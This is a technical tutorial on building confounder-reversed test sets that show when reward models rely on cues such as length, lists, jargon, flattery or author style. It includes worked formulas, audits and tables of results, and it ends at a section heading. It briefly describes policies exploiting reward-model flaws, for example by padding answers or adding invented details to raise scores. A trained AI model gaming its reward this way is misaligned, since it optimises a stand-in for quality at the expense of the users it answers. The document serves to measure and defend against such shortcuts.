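# Building Confounder-Reversed Test Sets for Reward Models

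## What reward models learn, and what a reversed test shows

A reward model is a program, usually an adapted language model, that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number as a stand-in for human judgement of the answer's quality. Developers use reward models to train chatbots and other language models on tasks for which nobody can write a rule for a good answer. The language model being trained is called the policy. Because the score is only a stand-in, it can depend partly on features that often accompany good answers without making them good, such as length, bulleted lists or agreement with the user. A confounder-reversed test set contains pairs of answers in which the worse answer has such a feature and the better one lacks it. A reward model that depends heavily on the feature will score the worse answer higher in many of these pairs.

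### From preference pairs to scores

Reward models learn from preference pairs, each made up of a prompt, two answers, and a label that marks one answer as better. The labels come from people or, as *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) notes, from automatic sources such as a known correct solution or another language model's verdict.

To turn labels into scores, developers mostly use a statistical model of paired comparisons that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out the steps. Each answer has a hidden strength, and the chance that a judge prefers answer A to answer B equals A's strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. Writing each strength as e^r, where r is the reward model's score, gives

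P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Training then adjusts the reward model to lower the loss

−log σ(r(better) − r(worse)),

averaged over all pairs. If the two answers score the same, the predicted probability is 50% and the loss is 0.69. If the better answer leads by 2 points, the probability rises to 88% and the loss drops to 0.13; if it trails by 2, the loss is 2.13. Only differences count, so adding a constant to both scores changes nothing. Quality appears nowhere in the formula. The loss falls whenever the labelled answer gains on its rival, whatever property of the text the gain rests on.

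Developers put the finished reward model to two main uses. In best-of-N sampling the policy writes N answers to a prompt and the system keeps the one with the highest score, which leaves the policy itself unchanged. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) the policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. Most RLHF set-ups subtract a penalty for moving far from the starting policy, so that training maximises

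average score − β × KL(policy ‖ starting policy).

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities have drifted from those of the starting policy, and β sets the strength of the penalty for drifting.

### How a cue comes to predict the label

A cue is a feature that correlates with quality in the training data but that the reward should not measure. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) formalizes this idea by calling a feature spurious if the expected true reward does not depend on it once the prompt and the answer's other features are known.

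A cue often predicts the label because both have a common cause. Suppose a developer collects one answer per prompt from a strong model and one from a weak model. The strong model is right more often and also writes more. Most labels then favour the longer answer, even if no judge cared about length. *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on the open language model of the same name, describes pairing answers from a model with 32 billion parameters, which the developers treated as better, with answers from a model with 0.6 billion. The larger model wrote longer answers, and models trained on such pairs often picked up the length along with the intended signal. For part of the data, the developers therefore capped the difference in length at 100 tokens (word fragments).

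Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, work out how much a cue gives away when every pair comes from the same two models. Let the cue appear in a share p₁ of the stronger model's answers and p₂ of the weaker model's. A scorer that sees only the cue, and guesses when both answers or neither have it, picks the labelled answer with probability

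½ + ½ |p₁ − p₂|.

If the stronger model uses bulleted lists in 70% of its answers and the weaker one in 30%, a reward model can get 70% of the pairs right just by preferring answers with lists. More data does not help, because the gap between the two models is the same in every batch. An overall gap of zero does not rule out the problem. A formatting habit can be more common in the stronger model's answers on mathematics and in the weaker model's answers on code, and a reward model can tell the two subjects apart and learn a different shortcut for each.

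Drawing answers from many models weakens correlations specific to one pair of models, but it cannot remove those that hold across models generally. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) describes a more direct remedy for training data, pairing bad answers from the stronger model with good answers from the weaker one. To get bad answers that were still hard to spot, its developers gave the stronger model a slightly off-topic version of the prompt.

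*Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) uses a simulation to show why a reward model would use length even when it has the full answer as input. In the simulation, a hidden variable drives both the quality of an answer and its length, and the human preference depends on quality alone. The reward model gets an exact measure of length but a noisy measure of quality. When fitted to the preferences, it puts a weight of about 0.53 on length, although the true effect is zero, because length carries some of the information about quality that the noisy measure misses. Real reward models are probably in a similar position wherever errors are hard to detect and length is easy to measure.

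### Two senses of "confounder"

In epidemiology, a confounder is, put simply, a common cause of the exposure and the outcome (Ikram, 2019, *The disjunctive cause criterion by VanderWeele*). In the example above, length is the exposure, the label is the outcome, and the confounder is the strength of the model that wrote the answer. VanderWeele and Shpitser (2013), in *On the definition of a confounder*, show that the older textbook definition, a variable associated with both exposure and outcome, is too loose, because adjusting for some such variables adds bias. They propose that a confounder should belong to a minimal set of pre-exposure variables that removes the confounding when controlled for, where minimal means that no variable can be dropped.

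*Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) describes how a labeller's expertise can be a confounder of this strict kind. Medical experts tend to ask specialised questions, which draw long answers full of jargon, and they also tend to prefer such answers. Their expertise affects both the text they see and the choice they make, so a model fitted to pooled data may predict that everybody likes jargon.

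Work on reward models often calls the cue itself, such as length, a confounder. This usage can be defended if quality is treated as the exposure and annotators slightly prefer long answers. Length then lies on a backdoor path between quality and the label, through the author's strength, and adjusting for length closes that path, as VanderWeele and Shpitser's definition requires. The name "confounder-reversed" follows this loose usage, since the test builder reverses the relation between the cue and quality. The strict sense still matters in practice because reversing length can leave other effects of the common cause, the author's strength, in place. For example, a short correct answer may come from the stronger model and have that model's tidy headings and assured tone.

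### The accuracy identity

Call a test pair aligned if the better answer has more of the cue, and reversed if the worse answer has more. Leave ties aside and let ρ be the share of aligned pairs. Among n pairs, a reward model correctly ranks ρn times its accuracy on aligned pairs, plus (1 − ρ)n times its accuracy on reversed pairs. Dividing by n gives

accuracy = ρ × (accuracy on aligned pairs) + (1 − ρ) × (accuracy on reversed pairs).

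A reward model that ranks 95% of aligned pairs and 40% of reversed pairs correctly has an overall accuracy of 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 40% = 84% on a test with ρ = 0.8. On a test with ρ = 0.2, the same model scores 0.2 × 95% + 0.8 × 40% = 51%, which is about chance. Each ten-point drop in the share of aligned pairs lowers its overall accuracy by 5.5 points, a tenth of the gap between its accuracies on aligned and reversed pairs.

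The identity shows that overall accuracy only loosely constrains accuracy on reversed pairs. With ρ = 0.8, a model that scores 84% overall could get anywhere from 20% of reversed pairs right (if it gets every aligned pair right) to 100% (if it gets 80% of aligned pairs right). The table compares four scorers as the mix of aligned and reversed pairs changes.

| Share of aligned pairs (ρ) | 95% on aligned, 40% on reversed | Always picks the longer answer | Always picks the shorter answer | 84% on both kinds |
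|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 84% | 80% | 20% | 84% |
| 0.5 | 67.5% | 50% | 50% | 84% |
| 0.2 | 51% | 20% | 80% | 84% |
| 0 | 40% | 0% | 100% | 84% |

A scorer that uses only length gets 80% on the ordinary split, four points below the first model, and 0% on a fully reversed split.

ρ varies considerably in real data. *RRM* (2024) reports that the preferred answer was the longer one in around 60% of pairs in one reward-model training set. Test sets can share the common cause found in training sets. In *Long-form RewardBench* (2026), for example, many of the better answers come from proprietary models, while the worse ones come mostly from smaller models and are more often short. ρ can even reach 1. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) reports that in the mathematics pairs of RewardBench, a widely used test set for reward models, the correct answer always had its final result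 in a LaTeX box and the wrong one always had it under a heading. When ρ = 1, the second term of the identity is zero, so the accuracy gives no information about reversed pairs.

An ordinary test can even rank the worse model higher. In another simulation from *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence*, a classifier could use an object's shape, which was the true signal, or its colour, which agreed with the label in 98% of training cases. The classifier that used both approached 99% accuracy in training but fell to 14% when the colours were reversed, while one restricted to shape stayed near 85% throughout. The effect is milder with real text. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar trained reward models on data in which they varied the correlation between an answer's truthfulness and how well it followed instructions. As they raised the correlation from 0 to 0.9, accuracy fell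 from 69.3% to 67.6% on new pairs with the same correlation, and from 64.5% to 57.8% on pairs with a negative correlation. Both features counted towards the true reward, so the experiment tested correlated qualities rather than a purely spurious cue, but the ordinary test still did not reveal most of the damage.

The identity is arithmetic and holds for any split. Using it to predict a score at a new ρ requires assuming that accuracy within each kind of pair does not change when the mix does. Reversed pairs may also be harder for reasons unrelated to the cue, in which case a low score on them partly reflects that difficulty.

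### Reversing, balancing and changing a cue

A fully reversed test sets ρ to 0 and measures accuracy where cue and quality point in opposite directions. It is a severe test of a scorer that rewards length, but it can't expose a scorer that penalizes length, such as the table's shortness scorer, which gets 100%. A reversed score therefore needs to be reported with the aligned score, or the two summarized by the lower one, which is the idea behind worst-group accuracy.

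Setting ρ to 0.5 removes the correlation, so the cue predicts nothing. For Curci and colleagues, ideal preference data may contain the cue in either answer, provided that a scorer reading only the cue does no better than chance. A balanced test set removes the advantage of using the cue, but its average can still hide a difference in accuracy between the two kinds of pair. The first model in the table gets 67.5%, and so would a model that ignored length and ranked 67.5% of each kind correctly. RM-Bench avoids this problem by crossing style with correctness and reporting the combinations separately.

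Another kind of test changes the cue while holding quality fixed. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) build counterfactual pairs, two versions of one answer that differ mainly in a single feature, and compare their scores. They argue that simple correlations are inadequate because they can mix several features together. A counterfactual pair isolates the cue's effect on the score, to the extent that the rewriting leaves everything else unchanged. Neither version is meant to be better, so the test measures a shift in score rather than accuracy. The shift changes a ranking only if it is larger than the better answer's lead on quality. If the worse answer gets a bonus of 0.3 for length, it overtakes a better answer that leads by 0.2, but not one that leads by 2. Wu and colleagues mostly use a related check, in which they apply the same harmless change to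 both answers and see whether the ranking stays the same.

### Why optimisation magnifies a small reliance

Accuracy depends only on which answer scores higher, while optimisation also depends on the size of the difference. Lamparth and colleagues give the known solution of the RLHF objective above: the best policy multiplies the starting probability of each answer by e^(score/β), then rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. Suppose two answers are equally good and the starting policy writes them equally often, but one scores 0.2 higher because it is longer. With β = 0.1, the optimal policy writes the longer answer about 7 times as often as the other; with β = 0.05, about 55 times. Yet the same reward model ranks all the reversed pairs correctly if the difference in quality is worth a full point in every test pair. Doubling every score would also leave the rankings unchanged, but it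 would have the same effect on the policy as halving β.

Best-of-N applies the same pressure through selection. Suppose length accounts for a fifth of the variance in scores among a policy's answers to a prompt, and that the length part and the rest of the score are independent and normally distributed. The highest-scoring of 16 samples will then be on average 0.8 standard deviations longer than a typical answer, and the highest-scoring of 100 about 1.1.

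A trained policy can also produce answers outside the range the test covers. In the simulated reward model, each added unit of length raises the score by 0.53 points, without limit, even if the content stays the same. Padding an answer is usually an easier way to raise the score than making it more correct, especially when the policy is already near the limit of its knowledge.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) measured the general pattern, using a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judges. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) summarises the finding that as the policy moves away from its starting point, the gold score first rises, roughly with the square root of the KL divergence, and then declines. Over-optimisation is the stretch in which the trained reward model's score rises while the true reward falls. In the 2022 experiments, the KL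 penalty did not measurably improve the gold score reached at a given distance from the starting policy, so a developer cannot count on the penalty to make up for a flaw in the reward model.

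## Choosing which correlations to reverse

A reversed test covers only the cues its builder listed, and a policy can exploit a cue that nobody listed. *DynaCF* (2026), which proposes a way to train reward models to resist shortcuts, notes that many existing methods rely on shortcut features fixed in advance. A builder can improve the list by counting features in the training data, checking how the data were collected, and searching the reward model's scores for errors. It is harder to decide which of these features are cues and which are part of quality.

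### Counting cues in the training data

The simplest check needs only the preference pairs and a rule for detecting each candidate cue. For each cue, the builder selects the pairs in which exactly one answer has it, because the other pairs carry no information about its link to the label. The builder then calculates the share of selected pairs in which the answer with the cue is the better one. This share is the ρ of the accuracy identity, measured on the training data. If it is well above 50%, the cue alone predicts the label.

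Bharadwaj and colleagues made this count for 2,500 pairs from the Skywork collection, an open set of about 80,000 preference pairs. All four reward models in their study had been trained on this collection. They treated the longer answer in each pair as the one with the length cue, and had GPT-4o label lists, jargon and vagueness. When only one answer was structured as a list, it was preferred 65.5% of the time. The figure for jargon was 54.4%. It takes about 500 pairs that differ in the cue to distinguish a share that close to 50% from sampling error, so a small audit can easily miss a weak cue or find one that isn't there.

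A raw share can also credit one cue with the effect of another, since answers with headings and lists tend to be longer. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, separate the two with a regression:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(α + βz + γℓ).

Here z is how much more of the feature answer A has than answer B, ℓ is the difference in word count, and β measures how strongly the feature is associated with the label when both answers are the same length. In data from LMArena, where users vote between two chatbots' answers, headings, lists and bold text were associated with a win rate 19 points higher, even after adjusting for length.

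A cue's imbalance in the training data is a poor guide to how heavily a reward model relies on it. Bharadwaj and colleagues measured reliance on counterfactual pairs by correlating the difference in the cue with people's choices and with reward models' choices. Averaged over length, structure, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness, the correlation was −0.12 for people, who slightly disliked the added features, and +0.36 for reward models, which tended to favor them. These correlations describe the rewritten pairs, not the training data. In the audit of the training pairs, jargon was almost balanced, yet the reward models disagreed with the human majority on more than half of the jargon rewrites. They disagreed on only about 15% of the list rewrites, although lists had the larger imbalance. A builder who kept only the cues with large imbalances would have kept lists and dropped jargon.

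Any pool that supplies test pairs needs the same audit. *UNMASK* (2026), an automated method for finding shortcuts in labelled text, found several in RewardBench 2. In the Focus subset, the strongest signals were mostly the length and formatting of the worse answers. In the safety subset, the odds of one label were 161 times as high when an apologetic refusal was present. In the subset on precise instructions, none of the 95 candidate features was significant. *UNMASK* notes that this could mean either that no surface signal exists or that the method's detectors cannot express it.

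### Traces of how the data were collected

Some useful predictors of the label come from how a dataset was put together. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, looked for them by training the same reward model on 25 different subsets of each of two datasets, so that each preference pair was in the training data for 20 runs and held out of the other 5. They measured how far the reward model memorised a pair by taking its chance of ranking the pair correctly when the pair was in training and subtracting its chance when the pair was held out. They then fitted a second model to find which of 84 features of the answers, together with facts about the users and the data collection, predicted this difference.

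In one dataset, PRISM, 21 language models had written the answers to users' opening prompts. Apart from the strength of the user's preference, the feature most clearly tied to memorisation was which language model had written each answer. The reward models were never given this information, but a language model's style can reveal it. The reward models ranked the language models much as people did, so favouring the higher-ranked ones improved accuracy on average. When a usually better language model had written the worse answer, however, accuracy fell sharply on held-out pairs but only moderately on pairs seen in training, which suggests that the reward models had memorised the exceptions.

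In the other dataset, Community Alignment, all the answers have a single author, and the trace came from the users. Held-out accuracy was much lower on pairs from people with at most a secondary education. These people did not differ from the others in English proficiency or in the topics they discussed, but almost all of them had joined in a second wave of recruitment. Verhoeven and colleagues conclude that the reward models memorised a trait of this group through its prompts and preferences. Their evidence is correlational and comes from reward models with 1 billion parameters, with a smaller check at 3 billion. Work on stronger reward models supports the finding about authors. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) found that five high-quality reward models had biases towards the styles of particular language models and towards answer order.

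A builder can look for correlations to reverse by tabulating the label against every column of metadata, such as author, annotator group, recruitment wave and source dataset. For authors, the builder can also compute how many pairs a scorer would get right by always picking the author with the better record. If that accuracy is close to the reward model's, the ordinary test is little help in distinguishing the reward model from that scorer. Pairing a weak model's good answer with a strong model's bad one reverses many correlations between style and quality at once, including some that nobody has named. Nemotron-Cascade used such pairs as training data. A low score on these pairs does not show which stylistic habit was responsible.

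Reversed pairs taken from the training data will make a reward model look better than it is, because the model can memorise them. Verhoeven and colleagues found that this also happens with length. Their reward models ranked pairs with a brief better answer, sometimes a single word, much more reliably after training on them. The researchers advise testing on data far from the training set, for instance by holding out whole user groups or all the answers written by particular models.

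### Searching for cues nobody listed

Counting training pairs cannot reveal a bias that a reward model acquired elsewhere, such as in pretraining. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) compares reward models built on two families of language model, Llama and Gemma, and finds systematic differences in the values they favour. The differences persisted when the researchers trained their own reward models using the same source and amount of preference data for both families. To find such biases, a builder has to examine the reward model itself.

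*Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2026) presents REFORM, a method that uses the reward model's scores to steer a language model towards answers that are good but score badly.

1. Take a prompt from the training data and a policy that already gives good answers by the dataset's standard.
2. At each point in the answer, list the k tokens to which the policy gives the highest probability. The method treats all of them as acceptable continuations.
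3. Choose the token with the lowest value of r(prompt, text so far + token) − α log π(token), where r is the reward model's score and π is the policy's probability. The first term pulls the score down, and the second keeps the text fluent.
4. Continue to the end of the answer. Keep the result only if it scores below the worse answer in the original pair.

The method finds bad answers with high scores by using a policy trained on preference pairs with the labels swapped and picking tokens that raise the reward model's score. It keeps an answer that scores higher than the pair's original better answer. The scores used to pick tokens are approximate, because the reward model is meant for complete answers and here scores fragments. Pathmanathan and Huang ran the search on the 5% of training pairs with the lowest loss, which the reward model ranked most confidently, and then retrained the model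 with the failures added.

Pathmanathan and Huang tested REFORM on two preference datasets about safety, with reward models built on Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 14B. For good answers, its search found variants that the reward models scored wrongly, while random edits and edits to named attributes mostly failed to do so. It had no clear advantage over those methods for bad answers. Retraining reduced the accuracy lost when they padded answers or repeated, capitalised or misspelled harmful words. The average improvement was 35–45%, although capitalisation was a partial exception. On unaltered pairs, they report that the Mistral reward model's accuracy fell from 63.28% to 62.69% on one dataset (a loss of 3 of the 512 test pairs) and from 68.75% to 67.01% on the other (9 of 512).

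A test builder needs only the search. It produces wrongly scored answers, which someone still has to read and group to identify the cues behind the errors. In this way the researchers noticed that the Qwen reward models had a weakness involving multilingual text that the Mistral ones lacked. The labels also need checking. The researchers used a language model to judge whether the variants were still good or bad, and an undetected change in a variant's quality would put a wrong label into the test.

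*Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, 2026) searches for descriptions of cues instead. A language model reads several answers to the same prompt along with their scores, and proposes features that are more common in the high-scoring ones. Another model adds each feature to existing answers, or removes it, changing as little else as possible. A feature counts as a bias if adding it raises the average reward but a judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, prefers the version with the feature less than half the time. The system then generates variations on the most promising candidates, tests them, and validates the remaining candidates on new prompts with three different rewriting models.

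The researchers ran this search on Skywork-V2-8B, which led RewardBench 2 at the time. Across 20 topics it produced 17 candidates, and 10 of them held up on unseen prompts for both the reward model and the judge. The oddest was a preference for three spaces between words. A typo in one sampled answer had led the system to propose spelling errors. The reward model penalised spelling errors and repeated words but rewarded extra spacing. On questions about events that never happened, adding plausible invented details raised the reward by 2.5 points on average, while the judge preferred the invented version only 16% of the time.

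The search can propose only features that occur in some of the sampled answers. When Wang and colleagues planted biases in a reward model to test whether the first stage would suggest them, that stage did best with features that were neither very rare nor nearly universal. The search will also miss any fault that the judge shares with the reward model. The reward model favoured lists in answers to how-to questions but not across a broad mix of prompts, so an entry such as "lists" may need to become "lists in how-to answers", with its own count.

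Movva and colleagues apply a similar idea directly to the preference data, without a reward model. They train a sparse autoencoder, a small network that represents the difference between two answers with a few of 32 features, and have a language model name the features. Across seven datasets, these features gave on average 67% of a trained reward model's improvement over guessing, so they missed a good part of what reward models learn. The method still found more than 1.5 times as many significant preferences as *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024), an earlier approach that prompts a language model to summarise preference data as principles.

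A candidate from any of these searches must be narrow enough to reverse. *RewardExplainer* (2026), which trains a language model to explain reward models' preferences, asks that each explanation describe one behaviour that a small edit could add or remove. "Opens by praising the question" meets this requirement, but "sounds professional" is too broad.

### Deciding whether a feature is a cue or part of quality

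Whether a feature is spurious depends on the true reward, which nobody observes. Researchers therefore use stand-ins for it, and their choice of stand-in can change which features they classify as spurious.

One stand-in is human preference on matched pairs. Under this rule, a reward model is biased towards lists only if it prefers the version with a list more often than people do. Bharadwaj and colleagues use this rule and found barely any bias towards lists, because the reward models preferred them about as often as people did. When they fine-tuned the reward models against each cue anyway, disagreement with people on lists rose from 12.6% to 17.3%. They attribute the rise to overcorrection, though with 100 pairs it could be chance. Human verdicts on such pairs can also be unreliable. Three people judged each pair, and the reported agreement on length implies that only about one verdict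 in six was unanimous, excluding ties and full splits. The average over many pairs is therefore a safer baseline than the label on any one pair.

When answers can be checked, a builder can hold correctness fixed and vary the style, as RM-Bench does. *SteerRM* (2026) notes that many reward models score near chance in that test's hard setting. The builder doesn't have to decide whether lists are good in themselves, because a correct paragraph is better than a wrong list even if lists help the reader. A reversed pair is fair even for a feature with some real value, as long as the difference in correctness clearly outweighs it. The same applies to length, since a long answer may contain useful detail and still reach the wrong conclusion. This rule doesn't help with advice, essays or other tasks without a checkable answer.

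The third possibility is a written specification, in which the developer states what the reward should measure, even where annotators disagree. This can be necessary for data like LMArena's, where Movva and colleagues found that refusing a request lowered an answer's win rate by 31 points, and that the refused requests were often harmful. A rule based on what LMArena voters prefer would treat their dislike of refusals as the standard. The researchers swapped the labels on the 1,000 pairs that showed this pattern most strongly and trained a reward model on the result. Its accuracy on the safety part of RewardBench 2 rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, where guessing gives 25%, with no measurable loss in its other abilities.

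The human-preference rule and a written specification can conflict directly over flattery. In matched pairs from Bharadwaj and colleagues, people chose the more agreeable answer about half the time, and the reward models chose it somewhat less often. Judged by human preference, the reward models penalized flattery too much, but a developer whose specification forbids flattery would not consider this a fault.

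Such conflicts support a more general objection, that preference data alone cannot show which features are legitimate, because a label records which answer won but not why. In Community Alignment, answers that stressed sustainability had a win rate 34 points lower. Movva and colleagues attribute this mainly to sustainability being irrelevant to the prompts, but a reward model could learn to penalize the subject even where it is relevant. People also disagree. Jokes raised the win rate on Reddit and LMArena but lowered it in Anthropic's HH-RLHF data. Community Alignment's annotators strongly preferred lists to paragraphs overall, but an estimated 18% of them preferred paragraphs.

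Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025) offer a partial answer in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*. They prove that, under certain assumptions about how spurious and non-spurious hidden factors produce text, the non-spurious factors can be identified from data even when the spurious ones are unmeasured. If real data fit those assumptions, this could separate a taste for lists from the other qualities that lists accompany. It would not tell a developer whether to honour LMArena users' dislike of refusals, which seems to be a real preference. The objection therefore still applies to features that people sincerely like or dislike, and the developer has to choose which of those preferences to honour.

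It makes sense to record that choice before scoring any reward model, because a builder who has seen a bad result can excuse it by reclassifying the cue as part of quality. The table gives a workable treatment for the main examples.

| Feature | What is known about it | Treatment in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Three spaces between words | The reward model likes it and the judge does not | Reverse it on any prompt |
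| Author of the answer | It predicts the label through style | Reverse it, and hold some authors out of training |
| Lists and length | They help on some prompts, and tastes vary | Reverse them where the answer with the feature has a clear error, and report by type of prompt |
| Flattery | People are about evenly split | Follow the written specification |
| Refusal | LMArena voters punish it, even for harmful requests | Make refusal the better answer to harmful requests and the worse answer to harmless ones |

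Lamparth and colleagues argue that correcting one bias can redirect optimisation pressure to another, so cues that a reward model currently handles well should stay on the list.

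## Selecting reversed pairs from existing preference data

The easiest way to build a reversed test set is to select reversed pairs from an existing preference dataset, which requires no new answers. If 80% of the pairs in the dataset are aligned on a cue and none are tied, the other 20% are reversed.

### Sorting pairs into groups

1. Set aside pairs that the reward model has not trained on.
2. Mark each answer for the cue. A token count is enough for length, but jargon or flattery needs a person or a language model to judge it.
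3. Sort the pairs by their combination of marks. A yes-or-no cue gives four groups: the cue appears only in the better answer (aligned), only in the worse answer (reversed), in both, or in neither.
4. Score all the answers and calculate the accuracy in each group.

For a group g containing n pairs,

accuracy(g) = (number of pairs in g with r(better) > r(worse)) / n

worst-group accuracy = the smallest accuracy(g) over all groups.

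This figure does not depend on the share of reversed pairs in the test, unlike overall accuracy. The two tied groups are a useful reference because the cue gives neither answer an advantage there.

The builder has to decide how large a difference in length counts. If any difference counts, a pair that differs by two words counts as much as one that differs by 300. Requiring a larger gap, such as 20%, gives a sharper test but leaves fewer pairs. Accuracy in a small group is noisy, and the lowest of several noisy accuracies tends to fall below the true minimum.

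### Waterbirds, CivilComments and WILDS

Worst-group accuracy became widely used through research on classifiers. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) defined a group as one combination of cue and correct label. For their Waterbirds dataset, they cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds appeared on water and 95% of landbirds on land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images showed a waterbird on land. In the test set, each kind of bird appeared equally often on both backgrounds, which made the rare groups large enough to measure accuracy on them.

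A network trained in the ordinary way averaged 97.3% accuracy when groups were weighted by their shares of the training data, but only 60.0% on its worst group. Two other datasets in the study showed similar gaps. The last row of the table comes from WILDS, a later collection of datasets.

| Dataset | Task | Cue | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Waterbird or landbird | Background | 97.3% | 60.0% |
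| CelebA | Blond or dark hair | Gender | 94.8% | 41.1% |
| MultiNLI | Whether one sentence follows from, contradicts or is neutral to another | Negation words | 82.5% | 65.7% |
| CivilComments (WILDS version) | Toxic or non-toxic comment | Mention of a demographic group | 92.2% | 56.0% |

Sagawa and colleagues also tried to train better classifiers, using group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO). Ordinary training minimises the average loss, whereas group DRO minimises the loss of the group with the highest loss. It does this by raising the weights of high-loss groups during training. At first this made no difference on CelebA, because the network had fitted practically every training image and no group had any loss left to reduce. After they added a strong penalty on large network weights, worst-group accuracy was 86.7% with group DRO and 37.8% with ordinary training. Without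 the penalty, networks trained the ordinary way got at least 99.9% of every group right on the training data, so the gap between groups appeared only on held-out data.

*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) assembles ten datasets in which the training and test data differ in ways that arise in practice, such as images from different hospitals. One is a version of CivilComments, which contains about 450,000 online comments, each rated for toxicity by at least ten crowdworkers. A classifier can learn to treat any mention of a group, such as Muslims or gay people, as a sign of toxicity. The test therefore measures accuracy on 16 groups, one for each combination of eight identities and two labels (toxic or non-toxic). Splitting by label matters because a classifier could be equally accurate on two identities while wrongly flagging harmless comments about one and missing abuse of the other.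 Giving toxic and non-toxic comments equal weight in training raised worst-group accuracy from 56.0% to 69.2% and lowered average accuracy from 92.2% to 89.8%.

Even with this much data, Koh and colleagues had to merge rare identities and triple the size of the original test set to measure each group reliably. Their smallest test group still had only 520 comments, while the largest had 14,179.

### Groups in preference data

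In *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025) applied the same construction to length. They split about 5,000 test pairs from Anthropic's HH data by whether the better or the worse answer was longer. The better answer was longer in 58% of the pairs. They then compared ordinary reward models with ones they had trained to ignore length. Their method fits a small network to predict the reward from length alone, then penalises the reward model for any correlation between its scores and that prediction.

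| Reward model | All pairs | Better answer longer | Worse answer longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, ordinary | 70.1% | 80.7% | 56.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, length-corrected | 69.8% | 73.6% | 65.7% |
| Gemma2-9B, ordinary | 66.4% | 80.9% | 47.6% |
| Gemma2-9B, length-corrected | 67.3% | 69.1% | 66.4% |

Overall accuracy changed by less than a point, while accuracy on the reversed pairs rose by 9 points for Qwen and 19 for Gemma. The ordinary Gemma model did slightly worse than chance on reversed pairs, despite an overall accuracy of 66.4%.

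Pairs can also be grouped by the kind of text they contain. *Rejected Dialects* (2025) compares reward models' accuracy on pairs written in African American Language and in White Mainstream English. Every model was less accurate on the African American Language pairs, by 4 points on average. Both answers in a pair use the same dialect, so the gap shows that reward models are less reliable on some users' language, not that they favour a cue in one of the answers.

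Some datasets contain more reversed pairs than others. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) examines preference data in which the preferred answers average 956 characters and the others 940, so pairs reversed on length are probably plentiful there. They should be scarcer where strong models wrote the better answers and weak models the worse ones, as in much of *Long-form RewardBench*.

### When the groups run out

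A large dataset usually has enough pairs that reverse a single cue, but too few that reverse several cues at once. Suppose each of five independent cues favours the better answer in 80% of 10,000 pairs. The expected number of pairs reversed on all five is 10,000 × 0.2⁵ = 3.2. With three pairs, the only possible accuracies are 0%, 33%, 67% and 100%. To expect 100 such pairs, the builder would need a dataset of 312,500 pairs.

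| Cues reversed | Number of groups | Expected pairs in each group | Expected pairs in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3,277 | 3,277 |
| 1 | 5 | 819 | 4,096 |
| 2 | 10 | 205 | 2,048 |
| 3 | 10 | 51 | 512 |
| 4 | 5 | 13 | 64 |
| 5 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

Koh and colleagues had the same shortage of comments that mention several identities, so they tested on overlapping groups, where a comment about Black women counts under both "Black" and "female". Preference pairs can be handled the same way by reporting each cue separately, which gives about 2,000 reversed pairs per cue.

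However, reporting results separately for each cue can give a high score to a scorer that ignores quality. Suppose a scorer picks whichever answer has more of the five cues. It is right whenever at least three cues favour the better answer, which happens in 94% of all pairs. Among pairs reversed on length, it is right when at least three of the other four cues favour the better answer, which happens in 82% of them. It would therefore get 82% on every single-cue reversed group. But it would get every pair wrong in a pooled group of the about 579 pairs with three or more reversed cues.

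Waterbirds avoids this difficulty by having only one cue. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (2023) criticises that simplification because real images contain several shortcuts at once, and it introduces a dataset of cars with two planted cues. Preference data also contain several cues, and these can overlap, as length and lists do. Overlap usually leaves more pairs reversed on every cue than the calculation predicts, but it makes the effects of the cues harder to separate.

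A regression can use all 10,000 pairs instead of a handful:

log odds of a correct ranking = β₀ + β₁d₁ + … + β₅d₅,

where each d is how much more of a cue the better answer has. The constant β₀ gives the accuracy for answers that match on every cue, and negative values of d give a prediction for reversed pairs. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) uses a regression of this kind, with length as the only cue, in a study of social bias. On pairs of short scenarios from a test of utilitarian judgement, every reward model favoured the longer text, with a coefficient of 0.07 to 0.14 per token. At 0.1 per token, ten extra tokens multiply the odds by about 2.7. Accuracy at equal length was still within 3 points of the raw accuracy, because the better and worse scenarios had nearly the same average length.

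The regression extrapolates to fully reversed pairs and assumes that the effects are additive and linear. The effect of length may not be linear. Zhao and colleagues found that reward rose almost in proportion to length up to about 100 tokens, then levelled off or fell slightly. A builder who uses a regression should allow for nonlinear effects and check the predictions against the few heavily reversed pairs that exist.

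### Wrong labels collect in the reversed group

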